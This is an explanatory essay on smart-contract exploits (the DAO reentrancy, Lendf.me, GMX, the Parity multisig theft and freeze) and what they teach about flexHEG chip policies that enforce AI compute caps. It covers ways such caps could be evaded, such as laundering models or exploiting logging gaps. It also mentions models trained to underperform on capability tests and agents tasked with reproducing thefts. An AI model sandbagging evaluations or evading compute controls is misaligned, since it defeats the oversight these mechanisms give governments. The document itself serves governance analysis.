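# Smart-contract exploits and what they show about programmable rules for AI chips

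## Smart contracts and chip policies as rule code

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds assets and moves them according to rules in its code. A blockchain is a ledger that no single operator can rewrite, because thousands of computers, called nodes, each keep a full copy and add to it by agreement. Ethereum, which went live in 2015, is the best-known blockchain for such programs. People trade its currency, ether, for ordinary money and use it to pay the network's fees for running programs. A contract can hold ether directly, or it can track other assets, called tokens, as balances in its records.

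Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, are a proposal to put programs with a similar job on the chips that train and run AI models, where the asset they control is computing power. Two rival states might agree not to train models above a certain size, and the chips would then block training beyond that limit.

Smart contracts and chip policies are both rule code, meaning code whose output decides what someone may do with an asset, whether money or computing power. Thieves have been trying to steal money from smart contracts for more than a decade, and the thefts are public. FlexHEG has no comparable history, so its designers have to learn from attacks on other systems.

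### How a contract runs

Programmers usually write Ethereum contracts in Solidity. A compiler translates the text into bytecode, the low-level instructions that the Ethereum Virtual Machine executes. To use a contract, someone sends a transaction. The transaction specifies which contract to call, which function to run, the function's arguments and, optionally, an amount of currency to send along (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026, *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*).

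For example, a savings contract might keep a list of balances and offer two functions, deposit and withdraw. Anna has put in 5 ether and wants 2 back. She writes a transaction that names the contract's address, the withdraw function and the number 2, signs it with her private key and sends it to the network. A node places it in a block with other people's transactions. The virtual machine then looks up Anna's balance, confirms that it is at least 2, lowers it from 5 to 3 and sends 2 ether to her address. Every other node repeats these steps. All the nodes end up with the same ledger because the machine handles one transaction at a time, and the same starting state and sequence of transactions always give the same result.

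Suppose Anna asks for 6 instead. The check fails and the machine reverts the transaction, discarding every change made since it began, including changes in any other contracts the program called. She still pays the fee. Each instruction costs a small amount of "gas", payable in ether, and the sender sets a limit in advance. A program that reaches the limit also reverts, which is how Ethereum stops an endless loop from tying up the network. But when one contract calls another and only the inner call fails, the outer contract can detect the failure and continue, keeping its own changes.

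Reverting works only while the transaction is running. Once a transaction has succeeded and the nodes have settled on the block, Ethereum has no function to undo it, even if it was a theft. Peng and colleagues contrast this with ordinary software, where operators can often contain the damage or roll it back. An exploit of a contract tends to cause an immediate and irreversible loss.

Anyone with enough ether to pay the fee can call a contract. Ethereum has no customer accounts to approve or close, and a new address is free. A contract can restrict a function to certain callers, but only if its programmer wrote a check for that. Contracts can also call other contracts, so an attacker can write one that makes dozens of calls in a single transaction. The attacker's contract can revert all of those calls if they don't turn a profit, so a failed attempt costs only the fee.

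Attackers can also study the target at leisure. Every node stores the bytecode, and many projects publish the Solidity source as well, since people want to see the rules before they hand over money. An attacker can easily copy the state of the whole chain to a private machine and rehearse an attack there until it works. Peng and colleagues used the same technique for research when they gave AI agents a copy of the chain from one block before a real theft and asked them to carry out the theft.

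A smart contract's code normally cannot be changed after it is published. Deployment is a transaction that writes the bytecode to a new address, and the virtual machine has no instruction for overwriting it afterwards. The designers chose this so that depositors who read the rules would know that the author could not change them later. But it also prevents the author from correcting mistakes in the code. Programmers can get around the restriction with upgradeable contracts, which pass their calls on to replaceable code, but depositors must then trust whoever controls the replacement.

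### The flexHEG proposal

The researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple devised the original flexHEG concept. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, including Dalrymple, give the fullest overview in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). They argue that each government would accept limits on AI only if it could confirm that its rivals were keeping to them. But thorough inspection would expose commercial and military secrets, and there is no inspector that every major power would trust with that access. They therefore propose using the hardware itself to check compliance.

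The design has two main parts. The guarantee processor is a small auxiliary computer between the AI chip and the rest of the world. It reads the instructions and data that pass in and out, and can sign statements about what it has observed. Its design would be open source, so that every party could check it for hidden functions. The secure enclosure surrounds the guarantee processor and the AI chip. If its sensors detect an attempted break-in, a mechanism wipes the secret keys and, if the parties have chosen this option, blows microscopic fuses that permanently disable the AI chip.

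Parties could use the device only for verification, so that it produces certificates ("this model took less than X computation to train") and blocks nothing. Or they could load a chip policy, the signed set of rules that the guarantee processor enforces (a "ruleset" in the flexHEG proposal). The chip's owner, a quorum of states or some other named group could have the power to change the policy. To keep devices current, Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip should stop working unless it installs updates regularly, for example every three months. The parallel with smart contracts is closest where the device enforces a policy. In a verification-only device, faulty code would lead to a false certificate, and people would still have to decide what to do about it.

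A cap on training compute is the standard example of a chip policy. Compute is counted in FLOPs (floating-point operations), each of which is one step of arithmetic, and the number used to train a model is a rough proxy for what the model can do. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how a device might count them. Counting is difficult because a large training run uses many thousands of chips, and the total can't be measured from any one of them.

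A single running tally can count the same operations twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back with a tally of 3,000. If A adds that to its own 2,000, it records 5,000 when the true figure is 3,000. To avoid this, each device would keep a log with a separate entry for every contributing device and attach the log to everything it sends. When it received another device's log, it would keep the higher figure for each entry. For a cluster with a million contributing devices, the log would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that such chips already exchange.

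A developer could also launder a half-trained model by stopping just below the cap, exporting the model and feeding it back in as if it were fresh data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that outside data should be accepted only if an auditor vouches for its origin or after a long wait. With a cap of 10^26 operations and a three-month delay, reaching 10^27 in ten instalments would take at least 30 months. They add that a developer could prove the data had waited long enough by pointing to its fingerprint in the history of a public blockchain.

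A treaty could state this cap in one line, but the code needs stored records, messages from other devices and a policy on outside data, and each of these could introduce a mistake.

The other standard example is a required evaluation. Dalrymple's talk *flexHEG* (2025), which serves as his specification, describes devices that encrypt a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) during any training run above a threshold. The developer could extract the weights only after the model had passed a set of tests. In one possible test, a second AI system would run on the same hardware and look for new ways to attack the first. Petrie and colleagues describe a variant in which the device requires tests at intervals during training and halts the run if the model exceeds some level of capability. They concede that nobody knows how to make such tests robust against a developer who trains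 the model to underperform on them, so the code could run as intended and still release a dangerous model.

### Grounds for the comparison

In his specification, Dalrymple asks for chip policies that the governing parties can update through a "smart contract like cryptographic mechanism", perhaps every ten minutes, so that they could respond to an emergency. The parties could also vote to change who votes, and could permanently rule out certain kinds of future policy. He also raises the idea of a tradeable token, like a taxi medallion, that would entitle its holder to run one advanced AI agent, with only 50,000 tokens worldwide.

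The resemblance in that passage is in how the rules change, and a chip could have such an update mechanism even if its rules were very simple. The chips are closer to Ethereum because of the first item on Petrie and Aarne's list of requirements, which says the device must be able to execute "general purpose logic" so that it can support guarantees nobody has thought of yet. Ethereum's designers chose general-purpose logic for the same reason.

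This property is called expressiveness. An expressive rule language can state many kinds of rule, including rules that use loops, stored state and calls to other programs. If a chip accepts only one setting, the number in "no training run above ___ operations", its language can state a single kind of rule, and a diplomat can check the setting at a glance. A chip with a full programming language can also enforce the evaluation rule, or a rule that depends on what another chip reports, but someone has to read a program and work out everything it might do. Petrie and colleagues say that if the parties want to forbid certain future policies, the rule language must be general enough to be flexible and simple enough for people to reason about what would count as a backdoor. They doubt that early versions could meet both requirements.

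A rule's expressiveness is different from the size of its trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for the rule to hold. For example, a contract that pays a farmer if monthly rainfall drops below 20 millimetres needs only one comparison, but the payment also depends on the weather service, the secret key that signs its readings and the compiler that turned the source into bytecode. A thief who steals the key can forge a reading that sends money to the wrong person even though the comparison works correctly, and a simpler rule language would not prevent this.

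The trusted computing base of a compute cap would include the operation counters, the clock, the enclosure and the keys of everyone who can approve an update. Petrie and Aarne favour a dedicated guarantee processor partly because it can be smaller and simpler than the AI chip, and so easier to audit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such mechanisms, notes that a single enclosed processor is easier to harden physically but is also a single point of failure. Losses from smart contracts are therefore a reason to use a simpler language on chips only when the fault lay in what the contract language let the programmer write, rather than in something underneath it.

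The case for learning from smart contracts rests on three similarities to chip policies, which are not equally strong. One is that attackers can have a lot to gain by breaking the rules. Contracts on Ethereum and compatible chains hold billions of dollars. Petrie and colleagues base their proposal on the assumption that AI could become as dangerous as nuclear technology. If it did, a government might spend far more to defeat a compute cap than any thief spends to exploit a contract.

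Hostile users are another, and they may be a worse problem for chips, because a chip policy restrains the chip's owner, who keeps it in their own building. Dalrymple wants the restrictions to hold even if the owner has covert help from foreign governments.

Chip policies may not be as hard to repair as smart contracts, because flexHEG devices are designed to let their policies change. But some parts of the device may have to stay fixed. Petrie and colleagues discuss a baseline ruleset, a restrictive fallback policy to which the device reverts when its current policy expires. It guarantees owners some computing whatever the authorities decide, but only if the authorities cannot force a change to it. As Petrie and colleagues acknowledge, this means the authorities could not reliably fix its bugs either. Permanent limits on future policies would need a bottom layer of firmware that is also protected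 from forced changes. The part of the device that resembles an unalterable contract could be quite small, but everything else would depend on it.

### The state of the proposal at the end of 2026

FlexHEG remains a research programme. The prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention takes high-resolution measurements of a chip's power use, which can help to identify the type of work it is doing. The full mechanism needs a processor that reads the chip's data and enforces a policy, which is far more than the prototype does. A year later, *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) still described the full mechanism as a feature of future chips, while older hardware would keep running for years with limited guarantees or none.

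Funding so far looks modest. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* describes a grant round for projects to demonstrate feasibility. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* gave expected awards of $2 million to $10 million for a wider field that includes location checks and bandwidth limiters. Petrie and Aarne estimated that an outside group would need $10 million to $100 million to build a working version.

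They also wanted deployment at scale by 2027, in time for the large data centres now under construction. They estimated that chips with guarantees built directly into the hardware would displace older ones in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer started work. Starting at the end of 2026 would put that between about September 2030 and late 2034. Retrofitting existing chips would be quicker, though an attacker might find it easier to separate the added part from the chip.

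The closest thing to a legal requirement is the Chip Security Act, a US anti-smuggling bill that would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists it among several chip bills that lawmakers wanted to attach to the annual defence bill. In early December, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed. Congress still had to pass the package.

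Chipmakers' ability to comply was in dispute for most of the year. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said that Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could comply, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm his account. Eastland reports that Nvidia announced at the end of November that it would require some cloud customers outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations.

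None of this requires a guarantee processor or an updatable policy. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. That version counts software, firmware, hardware and physical measures as a "chip security mechanism", and its examples include periodic on-site audits. Under that wording, the Commerce Department could accept having an inspector check chips against a list of serial numbers.

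## Reentrancy: how The DAO paid out the same balance repeatedly

The DAO (short for "decentralized autonomous organization") was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum and had no managers. Investors sent it ether, received tokens in return and voted on which projects to finance, with more tokens giving more votes. The startup Slock.it wrote the code. The contract went live on 30 April 2016 and within four weeks had raised about 11.6 million ether, then worth some $150 million. That was about 15% of all the ether in existence and, according to *A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on "The DAO"* (Mark, Zamfir and Sirer, 2016), the largest crowdfunding in history.

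On 17 June an attacker took almost a third of The DAO's funds. The contract paid out an investor's share before recording the payment, and the attacker's code requested the same share again before the contract updated its record. Programmers call this flaw reentrancy. *Temporarily Restricting Solidity Smart Contract Interactions* (2024) defines a function as reentrant if it can start again before its previous run has finished.

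### The split function

An investor in The DAO could not withdraw her ether directly. She could sell her tokens or "split", which meant moving her share into a new fund of her own. Splitting protected minorities because, if most voters wanted to spend the pool on a bad project, anyone who had not voted could leave before the money went out.

To split, an investor submitted a proposal that named a new curator, usually herself. (Curators vetted the addresses that could receive the fund's money.) The proposal had to stay open for seven days, though the result of the vote made no difference. She could then call the function splitDAO, which moved her share into a "child DAO", a new contract with the same code. After another 27 days she could pay herself out.

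Daian (2016), in *Analysis of the DAO exploit*, went through the function line by line. It did its work in this order:

1. It calculated the caller's share from her recorded token balance and moved that much ether to the child DAO.
2. It sent the caller any investment returns that the fund owed her.
3. It set her token balance to zero.

The attack exploited step 2. An Ethereum address can belong to a person or to a contract, and when someone pays a contract, the contract's code runs. Solidity's "send" instruction for payments gives the recipient only 2,300 units of gas, which is enough to log the payment but not to make another one. The DAO used a different instruction, which passed on all the gas remaining in the transaction. The attacker's contract therefore had enough gas to call splitDAO again, and its token balance was still recorded because step 3 had not run yet.

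The fund had not made any investments, so there were no real returns to pay in step 2. But the code made the payment even when the amount was zero, and a payment of zero still runs the recipient's code. The stolen ether left in step 1, and the attacker needed step 2 only to run code that repeated step 1.

### A worked example

Suppose the pool holds 100 ether, of which 10 belong to the caller and 90 to other investors. The caller's contract responds to the first two payments by calling the split function again, and then stops.

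| Event | Ether in the pool | Ether owed, according to the records | Paid out to the caller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Call 1 pays 10, then runs the caller's code | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| Call 2 pays 10, then runs the caller's code | 80 | 100 | 20 |
| Call 3 pays 10, then runs the caller's code | 70 | 100 | 30 |
| Call 3 sets the caller's balance to zero | 70 | 90 | 30 |
| Calls 2 and 1 set it to zero again | 70 | 90 | 30 |

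An invariant is a condition that must stay true throughout. Here, the fund must hold at least as much ether as it owes. This becomes false as soon as the first 10 ether leave the pool. In an honest split, it becomes true again a moment later, when the function clears the caller's balance and the fund both holds and owes 90. Normally nothing else happens between these two steps, but the attacker made more withdrawals before the function cleared the balance, leaving the fund holding 70 and owing 90.

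Ethereum did not revert the transaction because no step failed. Setting a balance to zero three times has the same effect as setting it to zero once. The attacker's share also did not shrink with the pool, because the contract calculated it from figures saved for that split.

In the real attack, a limit on nested calls allowed only about 30 rounds per transaction, after which step 3 would have cleared the balance and ended the attack. So before the nested calls finished, the attacker's contract transferred its tokens to a second contract. Step 3 then cleared an account that was already empty, and the attacker could start again with the full balance. In the example above, the fund would hold 70 ether and still owe 100, so the attacker could make another three calls.

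### The size of the loss

The attacker took a little over 3.5 million ether, usually given as 3.6 million. The dollar figures vary more, mostly because the price of ether dropped sharply when the attack began. Hacking Distributed, a blog by the Cornell professor Emin Gün Sirer and colleagues, put the loss at more than 2 million ether, or $40 million, in *Thoughts on The DAO Hack*, published that day. That early count used a price of about $20 per ether. DAO Wiki has the fuller count but values it at around $45 million, or about $13 per ether. *Making Smart Contracts Smarter*, by Luu, Chu and colleagues, gives $60 million, which implies a price of about $17. Daian's post opens with $150 million, but that was roughly the value of the whole fund. Reasonable estimates range from $45 million to $60 million.

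The thief could not spend the ether yet because it was in a child DAO. In *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability* (2016), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, told investors that it would stay there for about 27 days. He also advised programmers not to put more than about $10 million in a contract until they had better tools. During the delay, friendly hackers used the same exploit to drain the rest of the fund and keep it safe (Hacking Distributed, 2016). Ethereum's participants later changed the chain's own rules to return the money.

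### The warnings

Researchers had described the hazard a year earlier. In 2015 the Ethereum Foundation hired Least Authority, a security firm, to study the virtual machine before launch. Miller, Warner and colleagues summarised the results that June in *Ethereum – Incentive Analysis* (2015). People often call this work an audit, though Miller and colleagues wrote that it was not a "security audit" as such. They concentrated on Ethereum's mining puzzle and gas system, and thought most of the hazards in combining contracts were easy to fix. According to Hacking Distributed's *Scanning Live Ethereum Contracts for the "Unchecked-Send" Bug* (2016), their report anticipated reentrancy.

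Few programmers seem to have acted on that report. It also covered a related mistake, in which a contract sends ether and carries on without checking whether the payment failed. Hacking Distributed scanned the contracts on the chain in March 2016 and found 1,618 that used the "send" instruction. In 1,498 of them, a simple pattern search found neither of the recommended defences. The search could not confirm that all of these were exploitable, but the researchers read 36 suspect programs by hand and found the flaw in 32.

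In the best-known warning about The DAO itself, Mark and colleagues asked the curators on 26 May 2016 to block all spending proposals until Slock.it had improved the contract. Their seven concerns were all about voting and incentives, not reentrancy. For example, anyone who voted on a proposal could not leave until voting closed, so an investor who disliked a project was better off leaving than voting no. They also identified splitting as a weak point, but the attack they described did not use reentrancy. An attacker could buy into someone's child DAO, block them from withdrawing, and then demand a ransom.

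They proposed solving that problem by letting investors withdraw ether directly and immediately. If Slock.it had added instant withdrawals without correcting the order of the steps, the thief could probably have withdrawn the money the same day. Buterin's *Thinking About Smart Contract Security* (2016), written two days after the theft, says the waiting period greatly limited the damage.

In the second week of June, Peter Vessenes, a founder of the Bitcoin Foundation, published a blog post that warned specifically about the flaw and included sample code for an attack. He compared a vulnerable contract to a bank teller who changes a customer's balance only after handing over the cash, and who will take another request from the same customer in the meantime. On 10 June, Reitwiessner (2016) explained the same problem in *Smart Contract Security*, a post on the Ethereum Foundation's blog. The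 post uses The DAO's contract as an example of how to avoid a problem with loops, but does not mention that the contract was vulnerable.

ForkLog's *The DAO Eliminates Vulnerability That Allowed Endless Withdrawals from Some Accounts* (2016) reports that developers at Maker, another Ethereum project, then tested the attack on their own contract and found that it worked. A user called eththrowa read about their test and confirmed on The DAO's forum that its code had the same flaw. Slock.it posted a fix the next day and assured investors that their money was safe, reasoning that the flaw affected only the payment of returns and that there were no returns to steal.

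ForkLog's headline on 15 June was wrong, because Slock.it had corrected only the published source code. The contract that held the money could not be edited. It had a function for moving everything to a new contract, but The DAO's ordinary proposals needed at least 14 days of voting. The attack came on 17 June. Since a split had to wait seven days, the attacker must have submitted the split proposal by about 10 June, while the warnings were still spreading.

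### Two remedies and their gaps

Vessenes's post contained both standard remedies. One is to update the records before making any outside call. If splitDAO had cleared the caller's balance before paying her, a second call would have paid nothing because the balance would already have been zero. In the example, the fund would briefly have held 100 ether and owed 90, so the invariant would not have been broken at any point. The programmer also has to handle failed payments. Reitwiessner's corrected example clears the refund, attempts the payment and restores the refund if the payment fails.

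This remedy works only if the programmer notices every outside call, including the indirect ones. *Known Attacks*, from Ethereum Contract Security Techniques and Tips, describes a function that awards a one-time bonus of 100. It adds the bonus, calls the contract's own withdrawal function and then marks the bonus as claimed. The withdrawal function in turn calls the recipient's code, which can claim the bonus again before the first claim is marked.

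Slock.it's fix repeated the mistake, so an attacker could have emptied the corrected version too. The function that paid returns now correctly recorded each payment before making it, but splitDAO still called that function before clearing the token balance. On the second pass, the returns due would be zero, but the contract would still send a payment of zero, which would run the attacker's code as before.

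Some contracts can't finish updating their records before calling another contract. Buterin's example is an exchange that lets people trade any token. It has to call token contracts written by strangers, and what it should record may depend on whether a transfer succeeds. For such cases, he suggested that the compiler warn programmers unless they had used a lock.

A lock is a stored flag that a function sets when it starts and clears when it ends. If the flag is already set, the function won't run. A lock on splitDAO would have made the attacker's second call fail. But a lock protects only the functions that check it. RareSkills' *Smart Contract Security* explains that an attacker who gains control can call a different function in the same contract, or a different contract that relies on the same records.

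Programmers often don't lock functions that only report a value, because those functions don't change anything. But if another contract calls one during the gap, before the records are fully updated, the value can be wrong. A lending contract that uses that value as a price may then lend far more than the collateral is worth. This is called read-only reentrancy. A lock also works only if the compiler implements it correctly. In 2023, thieves exploited contracts whose locks failed because of a fault in the Vyper compiler.

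Buterin considered having Ethereum forbid re-entry, so that only one run of each contract could be active at a time. He thought this would probably create new surprises for programmers and that Ethereum needed a better solution. Checking the invariant doesn't fully solve the problem either. Hacking Distributed (July 2016) published an example of a carefully written contract that had such checks and could still go wrong.

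### Later thefts

RareSkills says reentrancy is probably the best-known flaw in smart contracts but accounts for only a small percentage of real hacks. It has still caused large losses since The DAO, in contracts whose developers could easily have known about it.

Lendf.me was a lending service where people could deposit tokens and borrow others against them. On 19 April 2020 a thief took about $25 million from it using imBTC, a token backed by bitcoin. The imBTC contract notified the sender of each transfer by running the sender's code, so what looked like an ordinary deposit in Lendf.me's program also ran code the thief controlled.

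Suppose the thief already has 10 tokens on deposit and adds 1 more. Lendf.me's deposit function calculates the new balance, 11, and then calls the token contract to collect the 1 token. The token contract notifies the thief's contract, which immediately withdraws the original 10. The recorded balance drops to zero. Then the deposit function resumes and records the 11 it had calculated. The thief now has the 10 tokens back and a recorded balance of 11, but only 1 token is on deposit. By repeating this, the thief built up false collateral and borrowed nearly everything else that Lendf.me held. The thief returned almost all of it within days.

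In July 2025 an attacker took about $42 million from the first version of GMX, an exchange for trading with borrowed money. One of its functions closed a customer's trade and paid the proceeds in ether. The function had a lock, but it covered only the function's own contract. When the payment arrived, the attacker's contract called GMX's vault, a separate contract, and opened new trades there in a way that skipped an update to the average price of existing trades. The stale average made the exchange's pool look more valuable than it was, and the attacker cashed in shares of the pool at the inflated price. GMX recovered most of the money after letting the attacker keep about $5 million as a reward.

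Reviewers can easily miss this kind of flaw. Each line of The DAO's split function was reasonable when read alone, and Solidity's designer had reviewed the code for Slock.it, according to Hacking Distributed. Daian suggested that reviewers tend to check one function at a time and assume that a call to a safe function will be safe. splitDAO was unsafe because its steps were ordered so that a payment let a stranger's code run before the last step. Cecchetti, Yao and colleagues argue more broadly in *Compositional Security for Reentrant Applications* that programmers don't know how to write code that stays secure when it is combined with malicious code.

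A compute cap could have the same flaw if a chip ran a developer's job before logging it. If the job could submit more jobs while it ran, each would pass a check against an outdated total.

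## Shared code: how one call froze 587 Parity wallets

In November 2017, a stranger destroyed a program that 587 wallets relied on. The wallets were built with software from the company Parity Technologies and held 513,774 ether, which their owners could no longer withdraw even though they still had their keys. The DAO's code had paid out money it should have kept, but this ether was never stolen and stayed locked in the wallets.

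The wallets were multisigs, which pay out only when a set number of key holders have signed, for example three out of five, so one dishonest employee or stolen key isn't enough to empty them. Many startups used Parity's version to hold the money they had raised by selling tokens.

### Thin wallets and delegated calls

A multisig needs a fair amount of code to keep a list of owners, collect their approvals and let them replace one another. Publishing code on Ethereum costs gas, and longer code costs more. As Qureshi explains, this gives programmers a reason to publish common code once and have other contracts call it. Parity put most of the wallet's code in a single library contract and gave each customer a short contract that held the money, the list of owners and the library's address.

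The short contract passed most requests on to the library. In Solidity, a contract's "fallback function" runs when someone calls a function the contract doesn't have, and the one in Parity's wallets forwarded every such call.

Each wallet used delegated calls to run code from a shared library contract. In a delegated call, the borrowed code runs on the caller's stored data and can spend the caller's ether, whereas in an ordinary call the called contract's code runs on its own data. Hacking Distributed's *An In-Depth Look at the Parity Multisig Bug* (2017) compares a delegated call to pasting the library's code into the wallet.

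Suppose Anna's and Ben's wallets use the same library. Anna requests 2 ether from her wallet, which forwards the request to the library. The library's code finds Anna's name in the list of owners stored in her wallet and sends 2 ether from that wallet. Ben's wallet is unaffected. The library is also a contract, so it has space for its own list of owners, but that list stays empty because the code normally runs only on the wallets' data.

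### The theft in July

Parity had already suffered one theft that year. The library's set-up function, initWallet, recorded who owned a wallet. It was meant to run once, when the customer created the wallet, but it didn't check whether it had run before. The short contract had no function called initWallet, so its fallback function forwarded any request for it to the library. A thief could therefore call initWallet through a wallet, name their own address as owner, and withdraw everything. Hacking Distributed calculated that one of these attacks earned 26,793 ether, about $6.1 million, for 60 cents in fees.

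On 19 July 2017 the thief took 153,037 ether, worth just over $30 million, from three projects: Edgeless Casino, Swarm City and æternity. Bitcoin Magazine's *White Hats Step In to Save Funds from Vulnerable Ether Wallets* mentions a second attacker, who took 3,916 ether from another project, Blocktix. Friendly hackers then used the same flaw to empty the other vulnerable wallets before thieves could. They rescued $78 million in tokens and more than 377,000 ether, worth about $72 million, and promised to return everything to the owners in corrected wallets.

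The flaw had been in the code since Parity published it in December 2016. The blog Hacking Distributed partly blamed Solidity, which at the time let anyone call a function unless the programmer had marked it as restricted. Its post *Parity's Wallet Bug is not Alone* (2017) describes a bug of the same kind that the author had found a year earlier in a wallet from another company, BitGo. But a stricter default might not have been enough for Parity's design. OpenZeppelin, a security firm, pointed out that each new wallet had to call initWallet from outside the library to set itself up, so the function had to stay public and needed a check to prevent misuse.

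Parity corrected the function by adding a check that stopped it from running if the contract already had an owner. Parity published a new library with this check on 20 July, and every multisig that customers created with its software after that date depended on that library.

### 6 November 2017

The new check worked for the wallets but not for the library itself, because it counted the owners listed in whichever contract's data the code was using. The result therefore depended on whether a request came through a wallet or went directly to the library.

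| Where a stranger sends the initWallet request | Data the check reads | Owners found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a customer's wallet, which forwards it | The wallet's | At least 1 | Refused |
| Directly to the library | The library's | 0 | Allowed |

Parity had never run initWallet on the library, so anyone could become its owner. Nobody did for three and a half months. mattcondon (2017), in *Parity Wallet Hack 2*, gives the times of what followed, in UTC:

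1. At 14:33 a user called devops199 sent an initWallet request directly to the library and became its sole owner.
2. At 15:25 the same user called the library's "kill" function. Only an owner could use it, and devops199 was now the owner. The function ran Ethereum's self-destruct instruction, which erased the library's code.
3. At 15:54 devops199 reported it on GitHub, a site where programmers publish and discuss code, under the title *anyone can kill your contract*. The report said, "I accidentally killed it."
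4. At 19:51 Parity published a warning.

The wallets' own data had not changed. Each wallet still had its ether, its list of owners and the library's address, but there was no longer any code at that address. Parity's security alert, reproduced in Crowdfund Insider's *Ethereum Parity Hack May Impact ETH 500,000 or $146 Million*, showed that in practice the wallets could now only accept deposits.

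The wallets reported no error. On Ethereum, a call to an address with no code counts as a success because no instruction fails. An owner who tried to withdraw funds paid the fee and received nothing. The user also noticed that the wallets' ownership check returned "true" for any address. The wallets passed back only whether the delegated call had succeeded, and it always did. The user worried that somebody might exploit this, but a false owner couldn't withdraw anything either.

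The frozen ether was worth about $154 million at the time. Early estimates, reported on 8 November, ranged from $150 million to $280 million because it wasn't yet clear how much ether was stuck (Shen, 2017, *Millions of Dollars Worth of Ethereum Got Locked Up. Here’s Why*). More than half of the loss was Polkadot's. The project, from Parity's founder Gavin Wood, had $98 million in ether frozen (O'Leary, 2017).

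The library was equally exposed whether the user froze the wallets by accident or on purpose. Kosta Popov, whose company Cappasity had about $1 million in a frozen wallet, said the user's other transactions showed a deliberate attack. But the user reported the problem within half an hour and made no evident profit, which fits an accident better than a theft, though it doesn't rule out vandalism.

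### The warning in August

Parity had known about the missing step since August, when a GitHub user called 3esmit pointed out that anyone would be able to call initWallet on the library and recommended calling it right after deployment so that nobody else could. Parity's postmortem, quoted in Naked Security's *Bug that deleted $300m could have been fixed months ago* (2017), says the company considered the recommendation a "convenience enhancement" and planned to include the change in a later regular update.

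According to Vice, Parity admitted in the postmortem that it could have initialised the July library by hand. This would have taken one transaction and required no code changes or action from its customers.

The postmortem also explains why the library had a kill function. The code came from an older multisig wallet that the Ethereum Foundation's developers, Parity and others had written and audited. That wallet included a self-destruct function so that owners could retire it when they no longer needed it. When Parity turned the wallet into a library, it changed as little as possible to stay close to the audited version. This is usually sensible, but it left the library with a function that only made sense in a wallet. Parity and the community reviewed the new version, but it had no formal audit.

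### What came from the language and what from Parity

The freeze required four things: a shared dependency, a privileged function that nobody owned, a destructive instruction, and wallets that could not switch to another library.

Parity chose to share code between wallets, though Ethereum's fees encouraged this and its virtual machine supplied the delegated call that made it possible. Sharing made the damage much larger. In July the thief had to attack each wallet separately, which gave rescuers time to save most of the money. In November one call disabled every wallet at once, so rescuers could save nothing. Sharing also helps safety, however, because reviewers have only one copy of the code to check.

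Leaving the library without an owner was a deployment error. Parity could have prevented it by using Solidity's dedicated "library" construct, which does not let code keep changeable data of its own. Such a library could not have recorded devops199 as its owner. Instead, Parity wrote an ordinary contract and treated it as a library. As another safeguard, OpenZeppelin suggested making the code refuse to run when someone called it directly instead of through a wallet.

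The self-destruct instruction was part of the virtual machine, but Parity could have left it out of its code. Without the kill function, the library's new owner would have controlled only an empty wallet. Each customer's wallet had its own list of owners, so owning the library gave no control over customers' ether.

Parity also chose to write the library's address into each wallet as a constant, so owners had no way to link their wallets to a replacement, as the law firm Proskauer (2017) notes. Parity could have provided a way to switch without asking owners to trust anybody new, for example by letting the key holders who approve payments vote to change the address. But the code for that vote would have had to be in the wallet itself, because a function in the library would have disappeared with the rest of it. The vote would also have given thieves one more function to attack.

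So most of the fault was in how Parity used the language, but the virtual machine made the final step possible by letting a program erase itself even though hundreds of others relied on it. Restoring the program would have taken a hard fork, a change to Ethereum's rules that all participants must adopt to stay on the same chain. Parity's proposals for one were immediately controversial.

### Restricting self-destruct

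More than six years passed before Ethereum's developers removed most of the instruction's power. The Ethereum Improvement Proposal *EIP-6049* (Entriken, 2022) warned programmers to stop using the instruction because its behaviour was likely to change. The change came with the Dencun upgrade, scheduled for 13 March 2024 (Ethereum Foundation, *Dencun Mainnet Announcement*, 2024).

The Ethereum Improvement Proposal *EIP-6780* sets out the new rule. Self-destruct still sends all of a contract's ether to an address specified by the contract, but it no longer deletes the contract's code or data unless the contract was created in the same transaction. Under this rule, devops199's second call would have moved the library's ether, if it had any, but left the code in place, so the wallets would have kept working.

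The stated reason for the change was a planned new way of storing Ethereum's data, not Parity's accident. Deleting a whole contract at once would have been incompatible with the new storage. The proposal adds that there were "no strong reasons" to use the instruction. But the upgrade did give programmers a guarantee they had lacked in 2017. *Next steps in the Purge* (Buterin, 2024) states it as an invariant: if a contract has code at the start of a transaction, it has the same code at the end. Programmers can now rely on a library's code still being there when a wallet needs it.

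The guarantee covers only the code, so a stranger who becomes the owner of an unprotected contract can still use self-destruct to take its ether. Upgradeable contracts look up the address of their code in stored data, and whoever controls that record can point it at an empty address, freezing the funds as in November 2017. The upgrade didn't restore deleted code, so the wallets that were already frozen stayed frozen.

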